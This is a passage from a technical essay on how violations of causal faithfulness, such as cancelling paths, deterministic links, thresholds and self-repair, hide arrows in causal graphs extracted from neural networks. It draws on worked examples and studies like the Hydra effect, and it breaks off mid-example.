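| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 0 | 0.41 |

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest methods for recovering a graph from independences. Following the description in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, it would handle these data like this:

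1. It begins with a line between every pair of variables.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning on anything. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent, so it deletes the line between them and records that the empty set separated them.
3. It tests the remaining pairs given the third variable. Both are still dependent, so it keeps their lines.
4. It now has $X_1 - X_2 - X_3$, with no line between the ends. If the middle variable isn't in the set that separated the ends, the algorithm treats it as a collider. The recorded set is empty, so the output is $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$.

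This graph is missing the arrow $X_1 \to X_3$, and its arrow between $X_2$ and $X_3$ points the wrong way. A researcher who trusted the graph would expect overwriting $X_2$ to leave $X_3$ unchanged, but raising $X_2$ by one unit lowers $X_3$ by half a unit.

If the noise is Gaussian, the wrong graph can generate exactly the same distribution, with $X_1$ and $X_3$ independent and $X_2 = 2X_1 - 0.4X_3$ plus noise of variance 0.8. The distribution is faithful to the wrong graph, so no test on the data can detect the mistake, however much data there is.

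In a neural network, the order of the layers can rule out the reversed arrow. If $X_3$ is in the last of three layers, a researcher can forbid arrows out of it, which leaves the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, still without the direct arrow $X_1 \to X_3$. But knowing the order also makes a better test possible. Regressing $X_3$ on both earlier variables gives the correct coefficients, 1 and −0.5. This test relies on causal minimality, a weaker assumption than faithfulness, which states that removing any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov condition. Zhang and Spirtes say that minimality generally helps little without strong knowledge of the causal order, but a network's architecture supplies that knowledge.

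CircuitLasso, Yin and colleagues' regression method, could also find this arrow, but a moderately strong penalty keeps $X_2$ and sets the coefficient of $X_1$ to zero, so the estimated graph is the chain again. The regression can also go wrong if the researcher has omitted a common cause.

### What single interventions miss

Suppose the researcher overwrites each variable in turn and lets the rest of the system respond. The table shows how much each variable changes per unit of change in the overwritten one.

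| Overwritten | Change in $X_1$ | Change in $X_2$ | Change in $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | | 2 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | | −0.5 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | |

Drawing an arrow for every non-zero entry in the table gives the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ again. In this chain, $X_1$ raises $X_2$ by 2 and each unit of $X_2$ lowers $X_3$ by 0.5, so $X_1$ should lower $X_3$ by 1. But in the table, $X_1$ doesn't change $X_3$. This mismatch suggests that an arrow is missing. In a linear system, the size of the mismatch gives the missing coefficient, $0 - (-1) = 1$. In a nonlinear network, the mismatch is only a hint, because a signal can also fade along a chain for other reasons, such as a later part having already reached its maximum.

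Mazaheri and colleagues build this check into their algorithm. After the single interventions, the algorithm adds an arrow wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, which restores $X_1 \to X_3$ as a candidate. It then tests the candidate by changing $X_1$ while overwriting $X_2$.

Other methods assume that this situation doesn't arise. Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, call their assumption interventional faithfulness. Let $D$ be a distance between probability distributions and $\varepsilon$ a threshold. The assumption is that

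$$D\left(P_{X_j},\; P_{X_j}^{do(X_i)}\right) > \varepsilon \quad \text{if and only if there is a directed path from } X_i \text{ to } X_j$$

The assumption is that changing a variable detectably changes the distribution of every variable downstream of it, and of no others. The three-variable example breaks this assumption. Two paths lead from $X_1$ to $X_3$, but $X_3$ equals $-0.5N_2 + N_3$ whatever value we give $X_1$. Changing $X_1$ therefore moves the distribution of $X_3$ by a distance of zero, which no threshold is low enough to detect. Intervening doesn't by itself remove the problem.

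Chevalley and colleagues prove that a linear model satisfies the assumption with probability 1, for $\varepsilon = 0$, if its weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Training doesn't set weights that way, so the proof doesn't show how often trained networks violate the assumption. They also study a weaker version, in which intervening on a variable need only change its direct effects, and suggest that it allows for cancelling paths. It would do so if $X_1$ influenced $X_3$ only through intermediate variables, but it fails in this example because $X_3$ is a direct effect of $X_1$ and still doesn't respond.

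Their algorithm would still put the three variables in the correct order, because the responses of $X_2$ to $X_1$ and of $X_3$ to $X_2$ are enough to determine it. This is valuable in genetics, where the order is unknown, but a researcher studying a neural network already knows the order and wants to find out which arrows exist.

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact to hide an arrow. If we change the coefficient −0.5 to −0.49, the total effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ becomes 0.02. Their correlation is about 0.018, and a standard test would need roughly 24,000 samples to detect it four times out of five. An intervention on a network has no sampling noise on a given prompt, but an effect of 0.02 would still fall below many thresholds for drawing an arrow. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) simulate such near-violations of faithfulness to test discovery algorithms for time series,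 both by tuning triangles like this one towards full cancellation and by shrinking true effects towards zero.

A high circuit faithfulness score doesn't rule out cancellation either. Suppose a researcher leaves $X_1$ out of a circuit and fixes it at its average. The circuit still reproduces $X_3$ perfectly, even though $X_1$ has a direct effect of 1 on it. If the researcher instead removed only the arrow $X_1 \to X_3$ and kept the route through $X_2$, $X_3$ would change a lot.

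Single interventions expose a cancellation involving a hidden common cause, such as $S$ in the earlier example $C = B - 2S$. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) describe a case with the same structure in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*. Overwriting the first variable cuts its link to the hidden one and reveals the effect. In the three-variable example, however, both opposing routes start at $X_1$, so overwriting $X_1$ sends a signal down both and the effects still cancel.

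Conditioning on a later variable can also create an independence. *Since Faithfulness Fails* gives a case with the same three arrows but different coefficients, for example $X_2 = 0.5X_1 + N_2$ and $X_3 = X_1 + 0.5X_2 + N_3$. Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_3$, because $X_3$ is a collider and conditioning on it creates a negative dependence that exactly cancels the positive link between them. Overwriting $X_1$ still changes $X_2$ by 0.5 per unit, so an intervention can detect this arrow.

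### Effects that depend on context

Faithfulness can also fail when only one path connects two variables. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR-type connections among the violations, alongside cancelling paths and deterministic relations. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair coin flips, and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each coin by itself is independent of $Y$, but together they determine it. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) generalises this to larger groups of inputs, where testing pairs isn't enough to detect the dependence, but notes that such relationships may not be common in nature.

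If we set $X_1$ to 1 in every case, $Y$ is still 1 half the time. Its distribution hasn't changed, so XOR also violates interventional faithfulness. But flipping $X_1$ in any one case always flips $Y$. Researchers can detect this dependence in a neural network by running the same prompt with and without an intervention, but the signed changes cancel if they average them over many prompts.

*When Dependence Disappears* gives a less extreme example from ecology. The effect of predator numbers on prey growth has opposite signs in two phases of a population cycle. If the system spends equal time in both phases, predator numbers and prey growth can look almost independent overall. Similarly, a feature that raised a logit on half of a dataset and lowered it equally on the other half would have an average effect of zero.

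### Exact copies and other deterministic links

In the worked example, regression recovers the missing arrow because $N_2$ makes $X_2$ vary separately from $X_1$. Without that noise, $X_2$ would be exactly $2X_1$, and no recording could separate their contributions to $X_3$. Coefficients of 1 and −0.5 would fit no better than 0 and 0, or −2 and 1.

Determinism breaks faithfulness even when no effects cancel. If $Y$ is an exact function of $X$ in a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, then $Y$ can't vary once we know $X$, as Li, Dai and colleagues explain in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*. $Y$ is therefore independent of $Z$ given $X$, although the graph has an arrow from $Y$ to $Z$. The PC algorithm deletes that arrow. It also deletes the line between $X$ and $Z$, correctly, because they are independent given $Y$. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets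 with latent contexts* (2023) points out that removing both links leaves $Z$ unconnected even though it depends on $X$ and $Y$. If $Y$ is an exact copy of $X$, conditioning on either one hides the other's influence on $Z$.

Li and colleagues, following Glymour, also describe a less obvious case. Suppose $V_2$ is a copy of $V_1$, and $V_2$ influences both $V_3$ and $V_4$. Only $V_2$ separates $V_3$ from $V_4$ in the graph, but $V_1$ separates them equally well in the data because it has the same values. As a remedy, they propose searching for the graph with the fewest arrows that satisfies the Markov condition. This works for some deterministic systems but can't identify the simple chain, because a graph with the arrows $X \to Y$ and $X \to Z$ fits the data with the same number of arrows.

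A hidden variable can cause the same problem. Suppose $Z$ influences $X$, $X$ influences $Y$, and we suspect that a hidden $U$ influences both $X$ and $Y$. If it does, $X$ is a collider between $Z$ and $U$, so conditioning on $X$ would normally make $Z$ and $Y$ dependent. Finding them independent given $X$ would therefore normally rule out $U$. Soares and colleagues show that this reasoning fails if $X$ is almost an exact, invertible function of $U$. Knowing $X$ then reveals $U$, so $Z$ and $Y$ look independent given $X$ despite the hidden common cause.

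An ordinary forward pass is deterministic, which makes its compute graph satisfy the Markov condition but also prevents the graph from being faithful. Given the prompt, all activations are independent of one another, even though the graph has thousands of arrows between them. Researchers who fit graphs to recorded activations avoid this by leaving the prompt out of the graph and treating the differences between prompts as randomness.

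Exact relations can still remain among the chosen nodes, particularly if a graph contains both a concept and the parts that make it up. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, give the example of a variable $Y$ that is the average of $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and influences a later variable $Z$. $Z$ is independent of the individual values given the average, and independent of the average given the individual values. Faithfulness requires a graph to represent both independences as separations, which is possible only if the graph also separates $Z$ from all of these variables together. The Markov condition would then make $Z$ independent of them, but $Z$ depends on them, so no graph can satisfy both conditions. A graph that includes both a supernode and its member features could have this problem.

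Merging deterministically related variables into one node, and keeping only that node, is safer than treating them separately. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) compares two ways of running the PC algorithm when one variable is a vector with deterministically related entries. The algorithm finds the link between the vector and its effect when it tests the vector as a whole, but misses it when it tests the entries separately and then combines the results.

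Most features in a network are probably not exact copies of one another, but near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. Let $X$ have variance 1, let $Y$ be $X$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let $Z$ be $Y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$ is about 0.1, which takes around 800 samples to detect reliably. If the noise in $Y$ has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, it takes around 80,000 samples.

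Interventions work much better against determinism than against cancellation. Overwriting $Y$ breaks its tie to $X$, and $Z$ changes. But this puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own, in which the copy differs from the original.

### Hikers, boulders and chains of arrows

People who see the chain $A \to B \to C$ in a graph tend to assume that $A$ influences $C$. Mueller argues that this is often a mistake when the arrows represent counterfactual dependence, meaning that changing the cause would have changed the effect. Mueller illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives.

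| Boulder | Hiker ducks | Hiker survives |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes |

The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have survived without it. The boulder affects survival by two opposing routes, one harmful and one protective, as the cause does in Hesslow's case. Here the routes don't need matching coefficients to cancel, because ducking removes the danger completely.

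Mueller takes from Joseph Halpern a set of conditions that guarantee that $C$ depends on $A$. There must be values $a_1, a_2$ of $A$, $b_1, b_2$ of $B$ and $c_1, c_2$ of $C$ such that:

1. setting $A$ to $a_1$ makes $B$ equal $b_1$;
2. $B = b_1$ makes $C$ equal $c_1$;
3. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are different;
4. setting $A$ to $a_2$ makes $B$ equal $b_2$;
5. $A = a_2$ and $B = b_2$ together make $C$ equal $c_2$.

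In the hiker's case, let $a_1$ be a boulder and $a_2$ no boulder. The hiker ducks if there is a boulder and doesn't duck if there isn't, but survives either way. So $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same, and the third condition fails. Swapping $a_1$ and $a_2$ doesn't help, because not ducking guarantees survival only if there is no boulder, so the second condition fails.

Halpern also gives a simpler pair of sufficient conditions: $A$ can bring about every possible value of $B$, and every causal path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$. Mueller expects both sets to fail for most parts of a neural network. Many neurons influence $B$ together, so $A$ alone can rarely determine its value. Many paths from $A$ to $C$ also bypass $B$. If $A$ and $C$ are two layers apart and the layer between them has $n$ neurons, there are $n$ paths from $A$ to $C$, and the number grows exponentially with more layers. The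 whole residual stream at the end of a layer would be a bottleneck for every path, but it is too large and mixed to interpret as one node.

This argument supports caution more than a claim about how often transitivity fails, because a chain that doesn't meet these conditions may still be transitive. Mueller introduces the first set as necessary too, but a network with $B = A$ and $C = A + B$ shows that it isn't. The second condition fails because $B$ alone doesn't determine $C$, but $C$ still changes by 2 for every unit of $A$. Mueller recommends saying nothing about the influence between two nodes with no arrow between them, unless the upstream node can determine the intermediate nodes or those nodes form a bottleneck.

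A threshold can hide the effect of a chain even when no opposing route cancels it. If each link passes on 30% of a change, three links in a row pass on $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. With a threshold of 5%, each link would count as an influence, but the first node would appear to have no effect on the last.

### The succession feature in Pythia-70M

Mueller's case study shows what a circuit can lose this way. Marks and colleagues had built a graph of sparse autoencoder features for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on texts where it continues a numbered list with the next number. They found one mechanism that copies earlier elements of the list and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second depends on a succession feature in the attention output of layer 3. That feature had no incoming arrows in their graph, so a reader could see that the model used it but not how the model computed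 it.

The original method kept features according to their estimated effect on the probability of the next token. Mueller reran it on the same texts, but estimated each feature's effect on the activation of the succession feature instead. Testing nearly 600,000 features one by one would have taken too long, so Mueller estimated the effects from gradients. Mueller then kept features above 0.4 and arrows above 0.04, and interpreted the features by hand.

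The new graph traces the succession feature back to the first layer. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. A parallel path starts with features that detect all commas and leads to features that detect only commas inside lists of numbers. The graph also suggests that the earlier interpretation of the succession feature was too broad, since the feature seems to respond mainly to numbers rather than to ordered lists in general.

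This is good evidence that a circuit built around the output can omit important earlier steps, but weaker evidence of cancellation. The number features might have had opposing effects on the output, or their effects might have faded below the threshold. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, since one applies to log-probabilities and the other to activations. Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and it covers one feature in one very small model.

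### Local links or a readable graph

Adding every local cause would make a graph unreadable. If each feature had ten causes above the threshold, tracing one feature back three layers could add more than a thousand others. Some wouldn't be worth including, such as the features in Mueller's graph for numbers inside a particular citation format. That format was common in that set of texts and probably has little to do with how the model continues a sequence.

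Which links to keep depends on the purpose. Mueller suggests that people who want to edit or prune a model may only need the parts that affect its output. Predicting how the model will behave on new kinds of text requires at least some of the local links, because these show what the parts respond to. Mueller's way of limiting the number of links is to use more varied texts, so that features specific to one format fall below the threshold, and to test the graph on separate data. However, a feature that matters only in rare situations will also tend to drop out.

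The influence measure Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs avoids part of the problem, because it takes the absolute value of every arrow's weight, so opposing routes can't cancel. In the three-variable example, ignoring the noise, the arrows into $X_3$ are rescaled to 2/3 from $X_1$ and 1/3 from $X_2$. All the influence on $X_2$ comes from $X_1$, so $X_1$ scores $2/3 + 1/3 = 1$, the maximum, despite having no total effect. Pruning by this measure would keep $X_1$, but it would also keep parts whose effects really do disappear before the output, and it could still remove an early cause whose share of the influence shrinks at every step.

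## Whether violations are rare coincidences

The three-variable example hides an arrow only because one coefficient is exactly minus the product of the other two. That looks like a coincidence, and the usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences almost never happen. The defence has three premises:

1. A violation requires an exact equality among the parameters of the causal model.
2. The settings that satisfy such an equality have measure zero, which means that they take up none of the volume of the space of possible settings.
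3. The parameters come from a smooth distribution, which gives zero probability to any set of settings without volume.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that violations of faithfulness have measure zero in linear models with Gaussian noise. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the same for discrete variables, where the parameters are the entries of probability tables. In both cases, the probability of a violation is therefore zero if the parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density.

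### The measure-zero argument

In the three-variable model with coefficients $a_{12}$, $a_{13}$ and $a_{23}$, the first and last variables are independent only if $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$. Meek shows that every independence the graph doesn't imply requires a polynomial equation like this one. Each such equation fails for some parameter values (here, setting all three coefficients to 1 gives 2), so its solutions have no volume in the space of possible parameters. In this example, they form a curved surface in three-dimensional space. A finite graph has finitely many possible independences, so the solutions to all their equations together still have no volume.

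Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extend the defence to variables of almost any kind. Such a general space has no standard measure of volume, so they prove that the faithful distributions for a given graph are dense and open. Dense means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. Open means that a faithful distribution stays faithful if the change to it is small enough, though the change may have to be tiny.

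Narrower classes of models need separate proofs. For two such classes, Boeken and colleagues assume that at least one member is faithful and prove that nearly all are. When a compute graph includes the prompt, no choice of weights gives a faithful model, so the defence can apply only to graphs that leave the prompt out.

Soares and colleagues mention another reason to trust exact independences. A coefficient can be exactly zero without any coincidence, because one variable may have no mechanism for acting on another, but no similar explanation exists for an exact balance between two separate mechanisms. If we find an exact independence in nature, a missing arrow is therefore the better guess.

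### Strong faithfulness

Meek was cautious about what the theorem implies for learning from data, and suggested that the interesting problems there involve near-violations. With a finite sample, a near-violation can hide an arrow just as an exact violation does.

Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption for this reason. A Gaussian distribution is $\lambda$-strong-faithful to a graph if

$$|\mathrm{corr}(X_i, X_j \mid X_S)| > \lambda$$

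for every pair of variables $X_i, X_j$ and every set $S$ that doesn't d-separate them. With a fixed number of variables, the PC algorithm becomes reliable if $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. As a rough guide, $\lambda = 0.01$ corresponds to 10,000 samples and $\lambda = 0.001$ to a million.

Allowing for near-violations gives the sheets in the cube thickness, and therefore volume. To measure this volume, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated 10,000 random graphs for each of several densities, with coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. Even for sparse graphs, with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the share that failed strong faithfulness was nearly 100% at $\lambda = 0.1$, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. The share rose with the number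 of variables and the density of the graph.

A graph fails if even one of its correlations is too weak when d-separation doesn't require it to be zero. A ten-variable graph has 45 pairs of variables and 256 possible conditioning sets for each pair, so it has 11,520 correlations. A failure rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the arrows are hidden. Uhler and colleagues don't report what share of pairs is affected.

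They also prove lower bounds for three families of graphs. The table applies their formulas to ten variables.

| Graph | Arrows | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (one route between any two variables) | 9 | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 10 | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One cause, eight intermediates, one effect | 16 | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |

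In a tree, no two routes can cancel, so every near-violation comes from weak arrows. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, most of the near-violations in trees disappeared. The exclusion made hardly any difference in the graph with eight intermediates, because large effects along parallel routes can still offset each other. That graph is the most like a neural network, where a whole layer of neurons may lie between an early part and a later one.

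The percentages depend on the coefficients being evenly spread. All the sheets pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so near-violations would be more common if more coefficients were small, and less common if more were large.

Most of the 11,520 correlations matter only if the causal order is unknown. In a neural network the order is known, so a researcher who records every relevant part can use regression instead, as in the three-variable example. But an extracted graph omits most of the network. *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* found that violations of strong faithfulness become more likely with many unrecorded variables. The algorithm predicts the effect of an intervention from a pattern of independences among four variables. It did well with few unrecorded variables, but with many it could do worse than simple methods that have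 no guarantee of ever being right.

### Nonlinear data

In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues studied near-violations in nonlinear data. They drew random graphs, computed each variable from its parents with a small, randomly initialised neural network, and then added Gaussian noise. For each dataset, they estimated $\lambda$ as the correlation threshold that best separated the pairs that should be independent from the others. In graphs of six variables with an average of one neighbour each, about half of the distributions were strong-faithful at $\lambda = 0.03$, and 20% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

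To test whether a low $\lambda$ makes discovery harder, they removed as many other sources of error as they could. They generated 90 datasets with five variables each, trained separate networks for every variable and every possible set of parents, and scored all 29,281 possible graphs. Scoring every graph would be impractical with many more variables.

| Samples | Datasets whose graph the search recovered, out of 90 |
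|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

More than half of the graphs were still wrong with 8,000 samples, and on average almost a quarter of the edges were wrong. The datasets that needed 8,000 samples all had an estimated $\lambda$ below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 had values around 0.2.

Olko and colleagues also compared four published discovery methods that use neural networks. On 90 distributions with ten variables, the rank correlation between $\lambda$ and the average number of errors was −0.46, so near-violations probably explain some of the errors but far from all. They write that every method got more than half of the edges wrong. Their own results don't support this. The best method had an F1 score of 0.85 on five-variable graphs, and another had 0.73 on graphs of thirty variables. (F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are right with the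 share of true edges that the method finds.)

This study tests discovery algorithms on synthetic datasets generated by networks with random weights, not on the internals of language models. The algorithms used only recorded data. A low $\lambda$ can come from either weak arrows or cancellation, and the study doesn't separate the two.

### When something selects for balance

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that the random parameters assumed so far are the wrong model for many of the systems scientists study. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, so the chance of picking one at random is zero. But people use them all the time, because they don't pick their numbers at random.

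Andersen makes the same point about living things, which must hold certain quantities steady to stay alive. Some sea slugs live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes with the tides and seasons. They can seal themselves off from the water, and their muscle cells have two ion pumps that together keep sodium and potassium in balance. The water therefore affects the cells by several routes, but according to Andersen these offset each other over the whole range in which the animals live. Slugs with poorly matched mechanisms would have died early, so the survivors' parameters cluster around the balanced values.

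The biological evidence in this example is too weak for the argument. In the passage Andersen quotes, the concentrations of both ions fall in less salty water and rise in saltier water. The slugs' internal salt concentration is therefore not independent of the water's salinity, though the balance between the two ions may be.

Mazaheri and colleagues make a similar argument about genes. Suppose gene A affects gene C directly and also acts on gene B, which compensates for changes in A. If a researcher suppresses A, the expression of C stays the same. Mazaheri and colleagues think such cancellations are very likely in practice because evolution favours stable systems, but they don't estimate how many gene pathways work like this.

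People can also try to make two effects cancel. Weinberger reports an argument by Cartwright and Hoover that violations are probable when a policymaker is trying to do this. Boeken and colleagues argue that faithfulness is typical, but they illustrate its failure with a thermostat. When an open window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room's temperature doesn't change.

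A smooth distribution can cluster tightly around the balanced values. The theorem still holds, so exact cancellation has probability zero, but near-cancellation can become common. Suppose the three coefficients in the three-variable model are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The total effect $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$ is then within 0.01 of zero in about 1% of cases. If selection has instead acted on the system so that the total effect follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is within 0.01 of zero in 68% of cases. Exact cancellation has probability zero in both cases, so we can't use the theorem to determine which kind of system we have.

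Andersen also argues that the difference between exact and apparent violations is of little use to an experimenter, who would need to know the causal graph to tell them apart but is running the experiment to find that graph. This is right for a biologist with noisy data, but a researcher who can measure small effects precisely is better able to distinguish the two.

### Effects that change sign

The measure-zero argument treats the strength of an arrow as a fixed number. In a linear system it is one, so an effect along a single route disappears only if its coefficient is zero. In a nonlinear system, the same change can have different effects in different states. *When Dependence Disappears* writes what an observer sees as an average over the states $s$:

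$$P(Y \mid X) = \int P(Y \mid X, S = s)\, d\mu(s)$$

Here $\mu$ describes how much time the system spends in each state. In the predator example, the effects in the two phases offset each other when averaged over $\mu$. The paper argues that this doesn't require finely tuned parameters, but concedes that exact independence is rare. For the effects to cancel exactly, the time spent in each state must balance them precisely. A rough balance is enough for near-independence, but the paper doesn't measure how often real systems have one.

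For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state. Suppose that ablating a feature raises a logit by 1 on a share $q$ of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is

$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

An even split gives zero, but a nearly even split can also hide the arrow. With a threshold of 0.1, the graph would lack the arrow for any $q$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

Researchers can create such a balance by accident when they design a dataset. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews, and the score is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". A feature that detects the word "not" might lower the score for "not good" and raise it for "not bad". If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the feature could have almost no average effect. The equal numbers come from the choice of prompts, not the weights. Using the logit of the correct answer minus the logit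 of the wrong one would avoid the problem here, because the feature helps with both kinds of review.

Cancellation over prompts can also mislead researchers when they check a finished graph. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what information a network uses. The experimenter replaces everything that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from other inputs. If the average loss (the model's error) stays the same, the hypothesis passes.

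Suppose a model is trained to output 1 if exactly one of two random input bits is 1, but it learns to always output the first bit. A false hypothesis is that it uses only the second bit, so the test replaces the first bit with a random one.

| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Loss before | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
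| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The false hypothesis passes perfectly even though it has no arrow to the output from the first bit, which is the only thing that affects the output.

The same thing can happen to a model that does much better than chance. Suppose a model is meant to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or 1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis that the model ignores the last entry is false. But replacing that entry at random leaves the average error at 2, because the error stays at 2 in half of the cases, falls to 0 in a quarter, and rises to 4 in a quarter.

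Both examples depend on the model making mistakes. If its loss were zero on every input, a replacement could only increase the loss, with no improvement to offset the damage. But no language model predicts ordinary text perfectly.

Comparing the loss on each input before and after the replacement shows that both hypotheses are false. The average absolute change is 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the second. Mazaheri and colleagues similarly suggest that experiments that measure only averages should test whether the whole distribution of the outcome has changed. This would work in many cases but would miss XOR-type connections, which comparing individual inputs reveals.

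Using averages can still be reasonable when a researcher only wants to explain why a model does well on a test set overall. Small random disturbances on individual prompts don't matter for that purpose, so an explanation can leave them out. But an unchanged average supports only a claim about average performance. It doesn't show that one part of the model has no influence on another.

The ACDC pruning algorithm measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the intact model's. This prevents cancellation at first, because the distance starts at zero and the first deletion can't reduce it on any prompt. After the algorithm has removed some edges, a further deletion can reduce the distance on some prompts and increase it on others, and these changes can again cancel when averaged across prompts.

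### What this means for trained networks

A network's initial weights usually come from a smooth distribution, but training changes them to reduce the loss. Training isn't designed to produce cancellation, but it could do so, for instance if a later part learns to correct an earlier part that tends to overshoot. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because animals face the disturbances their mechanisms protect against, whereas ordinary training doesn't ablate parts of the network. (Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, is an exception.) The theory doesn't establish how far training favours balance, so the compensation measured in language models is better evidence than either analogy.

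Soares and colleagues mention the argument that a missing mechanism is the best explanation for an exact independence, but this argument is also much weaker for transformers. Many pairs of variables in nature have no connection, whereas very few pairs in a transformer are unconnected, and trained weights are hardly ever exactly zero. An effect close to zero therefore usually comes from either a weak connection or several stronger ones that offset each other.

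On the other hand, researchers can measure effects in a network almost without noise. Mazaheri and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the smallest effect, relative to the size of the intervention, that an experiment has to detect. In a gene experiment, noise and the number of samples limit how small $\lambda$ can be. A researcher who reruns a language model on the same prompt can measure an effect down to the computer's rounding error. Generalising to other prompts still involves some sampling error. If an effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03.

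The pruning threshold $\tau$ therefore limits which effects appear in the graph, much as sample size does in other fields. An epidemiologist misses a small effect because there is too little data to detect it, whereas an interpretability researcher can usually measure the effect but chooses to discard it, because a graph that kept every non-zero effect would be almost as dense as the compute graph. Lowering $\tau$ is easy, but it brings back weak connections along with the ones hidden by cancellation.

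A direct census would show how common near-violations are. It would take all pairs of parts that have a route between them in the compute graph, ablate the earlier part, and record the change in the later one. If $T_{ij}$ is the average total effect of part $i$ on part $j$, on a common scale, the basic result would be the share

$$V(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of connected pairs with } |T_{ij}| < \tau}{\text{number of connected pairs}}$$

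A census of connected pairs is feasible for whole heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which form 11,298 such pairs. One ablated run measures a part's effects on all later parts, so the census would need only 156 ablated runs per prompt, plus one intact run.

This share wouldn't be enough to judge the faithfulness assumption, because most of the pairs below the threshold could just have weak connections. A useful census would also measure the effect along each route separately while holding other parts fixed, and count the pairs whose total effect is below $\tau$ even though at least one route has an effect above it. It would need to report the effects for each prompt, to catch those that cancel only when averaged across prompts.

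No one appears to have published such a census for a trained language model. Existing pruning results don't provide one. ACDC's 68-edge graph of GPT-2 small, for example, doesn't show how many of the discarded edges were weak and how many were strong but offset.

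## Self-repair and opposing paths

Evidence that effects offset one another in trained language models comes mainly from ablations that did less damage than researchers expected. Wang and colleagues found an early case, the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In this phenomenon, called self-repair, later parts change their contributions after an ablation and partly preserve the output. The ablated part then looks less important than it is, so a graph built from ablations can lack an arrow for a part that the network relies on.

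### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP layer, they measured the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and the total effect of ablating the layer. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

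McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. In the intact model, the late MLPs lower the top answer's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these MLPs lowered it less.

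Two toy functions illustrate the difference. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a part that normally equals $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$. Ablating $x$ has no total effect if $f$ is either of these:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

The table shows what happens when $u = 3$.

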